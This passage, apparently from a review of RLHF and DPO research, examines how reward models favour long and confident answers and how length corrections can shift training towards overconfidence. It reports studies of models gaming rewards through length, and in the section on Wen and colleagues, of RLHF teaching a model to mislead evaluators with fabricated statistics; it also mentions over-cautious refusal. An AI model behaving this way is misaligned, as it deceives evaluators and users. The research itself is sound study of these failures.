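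The effect of the KL weight depends on the scale of the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying every score by a number has the same effect as dividing the KL weight by that number. So two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different chat models. Scales vary a lot in practice. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, scored the chosen and rejected answers in RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. The average gap between chosen and rejected answers was 10.7 points for one model in the Skywork family and 2.8 for one from the Allen Institute for AI. Unless developers rescale the scores first, the same KL weight restrains a chat model far less when it is trained with the Skywork model.

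According to Lambert, the KL penalty is the most popular way of restraining a chat model during RLHF as of 2026, so the formula describes a common kind of training. But it simplifies that training. Real answers can't be shorter than zero tokens or longer than the developers' limit, each extra token probably earns less reward as an answer grows, and training usually stops before it reaches the optimum.

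### What happened to the answers

In the experiments by Singhal and colleagues, PPO more than doubled the average length of answers on WebGPT, from 100 tokens to 230. Answers on RLCD grew by more than half. Answers on Stack grew least, from 203 tokens to 257, partly because they had started close to the length limit.

Their sample answers show what some of the extra text contains. One user asked why adults don't roll off the bed. Before PPO, the model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards, it added that rolling is uncomfortable, that people fear getting hurt, that some choose to keep still, that certain medical conditions cause movement at night, and that medication or lifestyle changes could help. Another question asked which of four mixtures a magnet would separate. The earlier model chose paper and plastic cups. The later one correctly chose iron and aluminium nails,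 then explained why each of the other three options would fail. A few samples prove little, but in both longer answers the model tries to cover everything the question might involve, and its magnet answer is clearly better than the earlier one.

To measure how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the improvement remained. Few WebGPT answers from before and after PPO fell into the same band, which makes that figure less reliable, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a KL weight of 0.12 instead of 0.04. This time 15% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

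These results also roughly show how much the WebGPT reward model rewarded length. The average reward rose by 0.82 points as answers grew by 130 tokens, or about 0.6 points per 100 tokens. That is three times the slope in the worked example, and it corresponds to choosing the answer with 100 extra tokens about 65% of the time.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. An answer lost points for being shorter or longer than a target length, which was 156 tokens on WebGPT. They compared the resulting models using AlpacaFarm, in which OpenAI models replace human annotators. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length formula beat the fine-tuned starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the learned reward. In the same order, the figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

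The WebGPT results don't fit well with the idea that the AI judge simply rewards longer text. The model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the model trained on the learned reward, and won almost as often. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. Length-only training without the KL penalty gave an average of 167 tokens and a win rate of 53%. The researchers suggest that the penalty discourages repetition and other strange text, so the model has to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. If they are right, a reward for length alone can produce fuller answers, because adding relevant material is the least disruptive way for a model to write more.

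The researchers also changed several parts of the training to try to stop the growth in length. In the table below, each cell gives the average length in tokens, followed by the win rate against standard PPO according to the AI judge. Dashes mark combinations without a reported result. In several of these, the reward did not rise during training.

| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
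| Fine-tuned model, before PPO | 100 / 42% | 203 / 42% | 59 / 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230 / 50% | 257 / 50% | 94 / 50% |
| KL weight three times as high | 120 / 45% | 250 / 45% | 97 / 43% |
| Rewards rescaled during training | 128 / 49% | 249 / 46% | 82 / 41% |
| Penalty for length | – | – | 72 / 44% |
| Long answers left out of updates | 127 / 48% | – | – |
| Reward model trained on length-balanced pairs | – | 148 / 57% | 82 / 44% |
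| Reward model trained with added mismatched pairs | 139 / 49% | 256 / 58% | 112 / 44% |
| Reward model trained without the easy pairs | 141 / 44% | 244 / 44% | 97 / 50% |

Every change to PPO itself left answers longer than they had been before PPO. But answers did not have to be as long as standard PPO's to do well with this judge. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards removed nearly 80% of the growth in length, and the resulting model still won 49% of its comparisons with standard PPO. On Stack, balancing the pairs made answers shorter than the starting model's, and they beat standard PPO's 57% of the time.

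The run with the higher KL weight also roughly tests the formula, which implies that tripling b should cut the growth in length to a third. On WebGPT the growth fell from 130 tokens to 20, more than the formula implies. On Stack it fell only from 54 to 47, though the length limit had already restricted growth under standard PPO. On RLCD, answers became slightly longer. The formula explains why a small preference can have a large effect, but it does not reliably predict how long a particular model's answers will be.

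In this study, an AI judged the finished models and no people did. The researchers acknowledge that this judge may favour length, so the win rates are weak evidence of what users would want. The measurements of length, and of how much of the reward gain remained at equal length, don't depend on the judge. They show that on two datasets optimisation raised reward mostly by making answers longer, but not whether readers would have minded.

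### Direct preference optimisation lengthens answers too

Singhal and colleagues found that answers also grew longer under DPO, which has no separate reward model to enlarge the preference for length. On the same three datasets, average length rose from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. Each increase was smaller than under PPO.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) made the first detailed study of the problem in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and two sets of human comparisons. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of summaries of Reddit posts. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and smaller KL weights gave longer answers.

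As in the worked example, dividing the HH-RLHF difference of 3.9 tokens by a KL weight of 0.1 gives a rough estimate of 39 extra tokens. A weight of 0.05 gives 78, about enough to double an answer. The real increase at a weight of 0.1 was larger than estimated, with answers almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point, and further training made answers longer without raising it.

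Park and colleagues think the extra growth comes from how DPO behaves on answers unlike those in its training data. DPO implies a reward for each answer, equal to the KL weight times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. This implicit reward had little or no relation to length on the chosen and rejected answers in the data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers the trained model wrote itself.

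The measure itself may produce part of this contrast. The logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens, and each token in text that the trained model writes adds a positive amount on average. Longer answers would therefore tend to have a higher implicit reward after almost any kind of training. This makes the 30% to 46% weaker evidence of a learned preference for length than it appears, though the doubling of length still needs an explanation.

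Park and colleagues also found that a model's distance from its starting model, measured by KL divergence, was only weakly related to the length of its answers. With an added length penalty, models could move further from it and win more comparisons at the same length. This method of preference training can therefore change a model a good deal without making it much wordier.

### Do newer reward models have the same effect?

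Llama-7B and Pythia are small by current standards, and developers have since worked hard on their reward models, but more recent reports still describe the problem. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes it in generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement instead of only producing a number. These favoured longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Checking for the bias and trying to remove it before reinforcement learning often failed to stop it from appearing during training. The developers therefore monitored length throughout training and recalibrated the reward model whenever outputs grew for no good reason. This agrees with the finding for DPO that a bias can be nearly invisible in fixed data and still affect training, although the MiniMax result concerns long chains of reasoning,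 which users may never read.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports growth in answer length on the scale of the early experiments. It describes training Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores several answers to a prompt against one another. Average length on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests with an AI judge, rose from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With a correction for length, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the model's score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, an improvement comparable to or better than that of ordinary GRPO. The extra length therefore seems to have done little to raise the score. Qwen3-8B can also reason at length before it answers, so some of the growth may have been in text that a user would skip.

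The reward models themselves have changed more. Fein and colleagues tested four recent models and one from 2023 on 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts. The correlation between score and length within a prompt ranged from −0.06 to +0.17, and was highest for the 2023 model. On school mathematics problems, the correlations for the four recent models were all within 0.03 of zero, while the 2023 model's reached 0.30. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found, which came from different prompts and a different model's answers, but the difference is large enough to matter. Some newer reward models penalise wordy answers that are correct.

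Even a weak correlation between score and length can matter once optimisation begins. If scores for answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and the correlation is 0.1, the covariance is 5, as in the worked example. The best model under the objective would again add 50 tokens at a KL weight of 0.1 and 125 at a weight of 0.04. The correlations for the five reward models also averaged 0.10, ignoring sign.

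Training a chat model against such a reward model does not always make its answers very long. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps against one of the Skywork models, which had a correlation of 0.13 in the tests by Fein and colleagues. Without a length penalty, the trained model's answers averaged 204 tokens. With the strongest penalty the researchers tried, 8 points for every 100 tokens, the answers still averaged 170 tokens.

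## Confidence: why assured answers are rated above hedged ones

An answer can also win a comparison by sounding sure. Expressed confidence is how certain the text sounds, based on its wording ("it's definitely", "it may be") or a stated number ("80% sure"). Calibration is how well that certainty matches accuracy. A model that states 80% confidence in each of 100 answers is well calibrated if about 80 are correct and overconfident if only 50 are.

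Evidence that raters like long answers doesn't show that they like assured ones, because an answer's confidence doesn't depend on its length. "Sign in on the new phone and your photos will appear" is short and assured, although it is wrong for anyone who never turned on backup. A 400-word answer can cover three situations and still hedge its advice about each.

### Why assurance works as a clue

A rater who can't check an answer has to judge it by how it is written. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) argue that annotators take shortcuts, so they are more likely to judge an answer on superficial properties such as fluency than on its facts, which take more effort to check. They suspect that assertiveness also influences ratings, much as style and tone influence how intelligent and trustworthy a speaker seems.

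In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, mostly with prompts that asked for some expression of certainty. Answers with a phrase such as "I'm certain" were correct 53% of the time, and answers with a hedge were correct 32% of the time. A rater who knew nothing about the subject would therefore do better by picking the assured answer. But nearly half of the assured answers were wrong, and training that rewards assurance whether or not the answer is correct would make it a less reliable sign of accuracy.

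Hedging can also make an answer look less complete. "Your photos are probably backed up, but check first" leaves the reader with something to do. An answer that covers every case avoids this: "If backup is on, sign in. If it is off, use a cable." Both instructions sound assured, even though it is unclear which case applies. Raters' dislike of hedging could therefore be another reason why training produces answers that cover every possibility.

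A hedge usually helps people after they read the message, when they decide whether to rely on it, so a rater comparing two messages doesn't get this benefit. Zhou and colleagues measured the benefit with a game in which people saw a question about a capital city and an answer from an imaginary AI agent. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing if they chose to look it up. Half the answers were wrong, so anyone who always relied on the agent would finish with zero. When the agent hedged only its wrong answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time.

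### Raters overlook errors in assertive answers

To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues gave five models instructions that annotators could not see. One asked for authoritative, assertive and persuasive answers, and another for cautious, defensive and uncertain ones. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the models' news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

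| Style of answer | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misstates the request: crowdworkers | Misstates the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' own figures are less certain than they look, because the 300 answers were spread over five styles, two of which varied the complexity of the language. With about 60 answers per style, the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is only about seven answers.

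Other crowdworkers scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. These scores correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68, though Hosking and colleagues leave open whether assertive answers seem better or good answers seem more assertive. Cautious answers scored worst, while assertive ones scored only slightly better than answers written without a style instruction.

Cautious answers deserved part of the penalty, because the instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin instead.

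In a separate experiment with 900 answers, the researchers estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A model trained on such scores would lose more by declining to answer than by answering wrongly.

### The penalty falls on hedges

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same tendency in four preference datasets, including WebGPT and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, so a text containing a hedge was chosen about 47% of the time. This tendency is slight, and smaller than the tendency to choose longer answers in HH-RLHF.

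The researchers had expected raters to favour expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain", but found that these, like hedges, were more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). The figures are correlations, and hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so not every choice came from a person.

A model can sound confident without saying "I'm certain." In another of the researchers' experiments, 25 people saw only the opening words of an answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on openings that expressed certainty nearly 90% of the time, and on plain ones such as "The answer is" just as often. When the opening was a hedge, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time. Removing hedges in training would therefore be enough to make answers sound more confident.

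Misplaced confidence can also do harm in later exchanges. In a version of the capital-city game, the agent gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and was well calibrated for the remaining 30. Players made the right decision in 76% of the rounds with miscalibrated answers and in only 86% of the rounds with calibrated answers. When the agent had instead hedged five correct answers, players recovered to 98%. A rating of a single message can't measure this loss of trust, which builds up over many exchanges.

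### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether training against human preferences makes wrong answers harder to spot. For one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against either a general reward model built from Arena votes or one built from people's judgements of such arguments. For the other task, a coding model wrote short programs and earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

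They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements. The table's false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Passages, Arena reward | Passages, task-specific reward | Programs |
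|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| False approval before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| False approval after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The evaluators used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests the imperfect reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

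The trained model's arguments sounded more convincing for reasons besides tone. Before training, an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented or selectively quoted evidence more persuasively. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of its fabricated statistics. Wen and colleagues did not measure expressed confidence separately, so their results support the broader claim that training can make answers seem more correct, but don't show how much of that effect came from an assured tone. Raters with more time or expertise might also have caught more of the mistakes.

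### How reward models score a hedge

As with length, a slight preference in the comparisons can become much stronger in the reward model. Zhou and colleagues tested a 2023 reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, trained on the four datasets they had examined. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point difference between plain and hedged openings gives the plain one a 99.7% chance of winning, although hedged texts in the data had won about 47% of the time. The comparison is rough because the reward model was trained on complete texts but scored fragments here.

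In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two copies of the same complete answer, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even when the answer had lost its original comparison. They also picked the worse of two different answers much more often when it had the high confidence score and the better answer had the low one.

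Newer reward models still have this bias. Fein and colleagues tested the same OpenAssistant model and four recent ones on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. They compared plain answers ("The answer is ...") with copies that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Ideally, a hedge would slightly lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one. Overall, though, all five models scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. On one benchmark, however, the model from the Allen Institute for AI scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

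Hedging a right answer often made it score lower than a wrong one. When only the right answer was hedged, accuracy (how often the right answer scored higher) fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The OpenAssistant model lost 9.4 points, but its accuracy was already close to chance. The smallest of the recent models lost 30.6 points and scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one only about 28% of the time.

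A preference for length can't explain these results, because the hedge makes an answer seven words longer. Even the OpenAssistant model, which generally scores longer answers higher, gave the hedged versions lower scores.

The penalty for hedging also depended little on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On mathematics questions where the four recent models had ranked a wrong answer above the right one, they still scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version more than 99% of the time.

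Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty by identifying the direction in each model's internal representation that separated hedged answers from plain ones, and subtracting it before the model calculated a score. The average loss of accuracy from a hedge was then between −3.6 and 1.8 points, while accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Most of the penalty was therefore not helping the models identify better answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the penalty came from human raters, AI judges or the underlying language models.

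### A long answer can be an unsure one

A preference for confident answers would be hard to distinguish from a preference for long ones if confident answers were always longer. The cautious answers that Hosking and colleagues collected did tend to be shorter, partly because there is less to write in an answer that professes little knowledge, but uncertainty can also make answers longer.

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this "verbosity compensation". They gave 14 models questions with answers of at most three words and told them to reply as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. Any reply longer than three tokens counted as verbose. GPT-4 gave verbose replies about half the time, and the other models' rates ranged from 14% (Llama 3 70B) to 74% (Mistral 7B).

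The verbose replies contained less of the correct answer, with a gap of about 28% on questions about research papers. The researchers measured how many of the correct answer's words each reply included, with no penalty for extra words, so the measure should have favoured longer replies. The models were also less certain when they gave verbose replies, on all five datasets. The researchers measured uncertainty in open models by how low a probability the model assigned to its own text, and in closed models by how much the answers varied when the same question was repeated.

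Some verbose replies are small versions of the all-in-one answers that chat models give. Asked what costumes some teenagers in a story had to wear, a model replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the answer was bunny costumes. The list contains no words of doubt, and a longer answer that covers every possibility may also sound assured even when the model is uncertain.

However, four tokens is far short of 400 words, and harder questions could produce both wordy replies and wrong ones without uncertainty causing the wordiness. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare models before and after preference training, so their results don't show whether human ratings encourage the habit. Still, they found that a model's long answers are not necessarily the ones it is most certain about.

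### Does preference training always raise confidence?

Several comparisons suggest that preference training often makes models express more confidence. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer to a set of common-sense questions. Two models with only supervised fine-tuning gave a wide range of scores, while versions trained further with PPO or DPO mostly gave scores near the top. In their own training runs, standard PPO generally improved accuracy but made calibration worse.

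Leng and colleagues reduced overconfidence by changing only the reward model. They trained it further to score chosen answers higher when they stated high confidence, and rejected answers higher when they stated low confidence. With this reward model, Llama 3 8B's average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on school mathematics was 6.44 points smaller than with standard PPO, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. This is good evidence that the reward model causes some of the overconfidence.

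Another proposed cause is pre-training. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes a suggestion that models learn misleading associations from online forums, where questions are often confident and answers often contain hedges. That might explain poor calibration, but not the change in how often models hedge. Zhou and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-3 and found that the versions from before RLHF used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the version trained with RLHF used fewer.

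Models can become overconfident without any human ratings. Suppose a model states confidence c in an answer that has probability p of being right. The Brier score, a standard measure of calibration, penalises the squared difference between c and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is smallest when c equals p, so a reward based on this score encourages honest confidence. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is correct ignores c, and a rater who can't check the answer may reward a higher c whatever the value of p. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tests a range of rewards on small models solving mathematics problems. Brier-based rewards led to well-calibrated models in its main example, while rewards that did less to discourage overconfidence generally led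 to more of it.

A reward model that strongly penalizes hedging doesn't guarantee a more confident chat model. The clearest example comes from Lamparth and colleagues. Their chat model kept its starting level of expressed confidence throughout preference training unless they added a length penalty, even though the Skywork reward model they used lost 27.1 points of accuracy in tests by Fein and colleagues when the right answer was hedged.

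The difference may be due to the models each study started with. Leng and colleagues began with models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, whereas Lamparth and colleagues began with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already put through preference training. If that earlier training had removed most of the hedges, further training could have removed only a few more. Training the same base model in stages, and measuring its confidence after each stage, would show whether most of the increase happens early.

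## Correcting for length while still rating single answers

Removing length from the reward may not be enough, because raters may prefer long answers for looking complete and sounding sure. A model that can no longer gain reward by writing more might then gain it some other way. If raters' liking for length were the only problem, the correction would lead models to write only as much as a question needs, even with raters still judging one message at a time.

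### Four ways to take length out of the reward

The simplest correction is a fixed penalty for each token. The reward becomes

R(answer) − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

where λ (lambda) is the price of 100 tokens. In the earlier worked example, raters' liking for length was worth 0.2 points per 100 tokens, so a λ of 0.2 would cancel it exactly. In practice nobody knows the right price. The formula also charges as much for the 400th token as for the 40th.

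A second method trains an extra reward model to capture the effect of length. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models together on the same comparisons. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The other had only 560 million, learned at a faster rate and received text with random noise added, so it could pick up little beyond coarse features such as length. Training combined the two models' outputs into one prediction of the rater's choice. When the small model had already predicted that the longer answer would win, the main model had less left to explain, so it learned less from length. They then discarded the small model and used only the main one to train the chat model.

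With Alpaca, a fine-tuned Llama model, ordinary PPO lengthened answers to HH-RLHF prompts by 34%, and PPO with the corrected reward lengthened them by 14%. Human evaluators preferred the corrected model's answers to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time, counting ties as half, though they judged only a limited number of answers. Shen and colleagues say their method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it. For Alpaca, the correlation between reward and length fell only from about 0.18 to 0.14. The method doesn't force the small model to learn only length, so it may also learn other easy clues, such as formatting.

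Zhao and colleagues measure the effect of length before removing it. They first train an ordinary reward model, which has the length bias. Next they train a small network to predict, from an answer's length alone, how the reward model's scores vary with length. Finally they alternate between training the two. They train the reward model to predict raters' choices while keeping its scores as uncorrelated as possible with the network's predictions, and they repeatedly refit the network to whatever effect of length remains.

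The fitted curve rises steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattens, in some cases sloping slightly downwards. A fixed penalty per token therefore corrects too little for added length in short answers and too much in long ones. The curve comes from HH-RLHF, where answers are fairly short, so it may flatten at a different length in other data.

Before the correction, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with raters on 81% of pairs where they chose the longer answer and 57% where they chose the shorter one. After it, the figures were 74% and 66%, and overall agreement barely changed. The researchers also used each reward model to relabel a set of comparisons, then trained chat models on the new labels with DPO. Answers averaged 174 tokens with labels from the corrected reward model and 254 with labels from the uncorrected one. The method treats any link between score and length as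 bias, although Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer more detailed answers.

The fourth method, from Fein and colleagues, works on a finished reward model without retraining it. It is the technique that removed most of the penalty for hedging, applied to length. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average these lists over verbose correct answers, subtract the average over concise correct answers to the same questions, and rescale the result to get a direction, p. For each new answer, they replace h with

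h − (p · h) p

which removes the part of h that lies along the length direction. The reward model then calculates its score from what is left. Across five reward models, this lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

### What length-controlled win rates estimate

An AI judge biased toward long answers may give a corrected model a lower score because its answers are shorter. Researchers therefore often report a length-controlled win rate as well as the ordinary one. AlpacaEval's version uses a statistical model of the judge's choices to estimate how often a chat model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers.

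In the DPO experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the correction by Zhao and colleagues raised the length-controlled win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%. The ordinary win rate also rose, from 61.7% to 67.3%, so the shorter answers did better with GPT-4 as the judge even without an adjustment for length. The rise in the ordinary win rate is better evidence of improvement than the controlled figure alone, because it doesn't depend on a hypothetical comparison.

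The adjustment also removes only part of the effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with a model that followed instructions about length. Its length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

Length control also does little to raise the rating of a clarifying question. It can correct for the question's shortness, but the rating still leaves out the advice that the user's reply would make possible.

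### Corrections that go too far

Removing a preference for long answers can leave a preference for short ones. Fein and colleagues tested for this with school mathematics problems, where an answer can grow without becoming more or less correct. For each problem they collected a concise right answer (171 words on average) and a wrong answer of similar length (184 words). They then had a language model expand the right answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would choose the right answer over the wrong one equally often in both versions.

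The table shows how often each reward model scored the right answer above the wrong one, before and after the researchers removed the length direction.

| Reward model | Concise right answer: before | Verbose right answer: before | Concise right answer: after | Verbose right answer: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
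| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The 2023 model usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not it was right. With the length direction removed, it did slightly worse than chance on both versions. All four recent models had the opposite problem of favoring shorter answers. The one from the Allen Institute for AI scored a shorter wrong answer above the verbose right one about 44% of the time.

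Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity. A reader might reasonably dislike padding too, but not enough to prefer a wrong answer. The test had no verbose wrong answers, so some of the drop could also come from long solutions being harder to follow rather than from a penalty on length.

A correction can also reduce length bias on the wrong measure. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a curve of reward against length across answers to many prompts and subtracts it from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested it on the same five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length, ignoring sign, fell from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to different prompts. But a chat model in training raises its reward by writing a better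 answer to a given prompt, so the correlation among answers to the same prompt is the relevant one. The average size of that correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and three of the recent reward models switched from scoring longer answers higher to scoring shorter ones higher.

A curve fitted across all prompts mixes the effect of adding words to one answer with differences between questions. Removing the length direction did better, reducing the same-prompt correlation between length and reward to 0.04. The comparison isn't fully independent, since Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers. They also did not tune the rival method for each reward model.

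Some prompts call for a long answer. Lamparth and colleagues cite tests by Bu and colleagues (2025) of two other corrections, one that balances the training pairs by length and one that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

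### Shorter, but overconfident and less accurate

The reward models in these tests mostly scored existing answers. To see what a chat model does when longer answers no longer score higher, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the per-token penalty. The model wrote four answers of at most 256 tokens to each training prompt. The Skywork model built on Llama 8B scored them, and the researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They trained four models at each setting, with different random seeds.

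They then gave the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and 1,000 factual questions without answer options from TriviaQA. For each TriviaQA answer, the models also gave an estimate of how likely it was to be right.

| | Before this training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
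| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Separation of right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. The last row shows the chance that the model's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that its confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

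The penalty shortened answers as intended, and MMLU accuracy held steady. But at the strongest setting, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while stated confidence rose. Training without a penalty had neither effect, which suggests the penalty caused both. Accuracy and confidence changed in the same directions at the middle setting, but those changes were at or near the limit of what four seeds can detect. Even the large drop at the strongest setting is imprecisely measured, since the 95% interval for final accuracy at that setting is 29% to 52%.

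Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which suppressing one feature that a reward model overvalues redirects training towards another. Their explanation is that the reward model scores confident answers higher and hedges add length, so a model that drops its hedges gains reward for both confidence and brevity. They did not check whether confidence earned more reward in the trained models' answers.

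The figures fit only part of that explanation. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without a penalty and by 43 points with the strongest one. Of the 19-point increase, 4 points came from higher confidence and 15 from lower accuracy. The model became more overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often without becoming less confident. Dropping a hedge doesn't by itself make a right answer wrong, so something else must have damaged the model's recall of facts or its ability to express them. The steady MMLU score is evidence against a general loss of ability, though MMLU is multiple choice, which is an easier test of knowledge than producing a name.

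Training could also shift toward traits other than confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the same reward model by Wang and colleagues (2026), which found 10 features that the reward model favoured but a stronger AI judge marked down, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. When Miao and colleagues (2025) re-tested a length penalty in earlier work, the remaining fault was over-cautious refusal, nearly the opposite of overconfidence. The new experiment found no clear change in how often the models agreed with a user who challenged a correct answer.

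These results come from one small chat model, one reward model and one set of prompts. The researchers also did not measure whether the penalty led to more refusals. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do harm that a general knowledge test misses, but not how often this happens.

### Why tests on fixed answers cannot reveal the change

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on pairs of answers collected beforehand. This test can show that the scores no longer correlate with length, but not what a chat model will write after being trained on those scores, because the test answers stay the same whichever model is trained.

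The earlier rule, that optimisation shifts a feature's average by its covariance with the reward divided by the KL weight b, shows why this matters. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed and the correction subtracts t points per token. The penalty then changes average confidence by

−t × (covariance of length and confidence) / b

The covariance depends on the chat model's answers before training. With t at 0.002, b at 0.1 and a standard deviation in answer length of 50 tokens, the penalty shortens answers by an average of 50 tokens. Suppose confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, has a standard deviation of 10 points. The same penalty then raises average confidence by 2 points if the correlation between length and confidence is −0.2, and lowers it by 2 points if the correlation is +0.2. The reward model and the correction are the same in both cases, so testing them on a fixed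 set of answers gives the same result in both.

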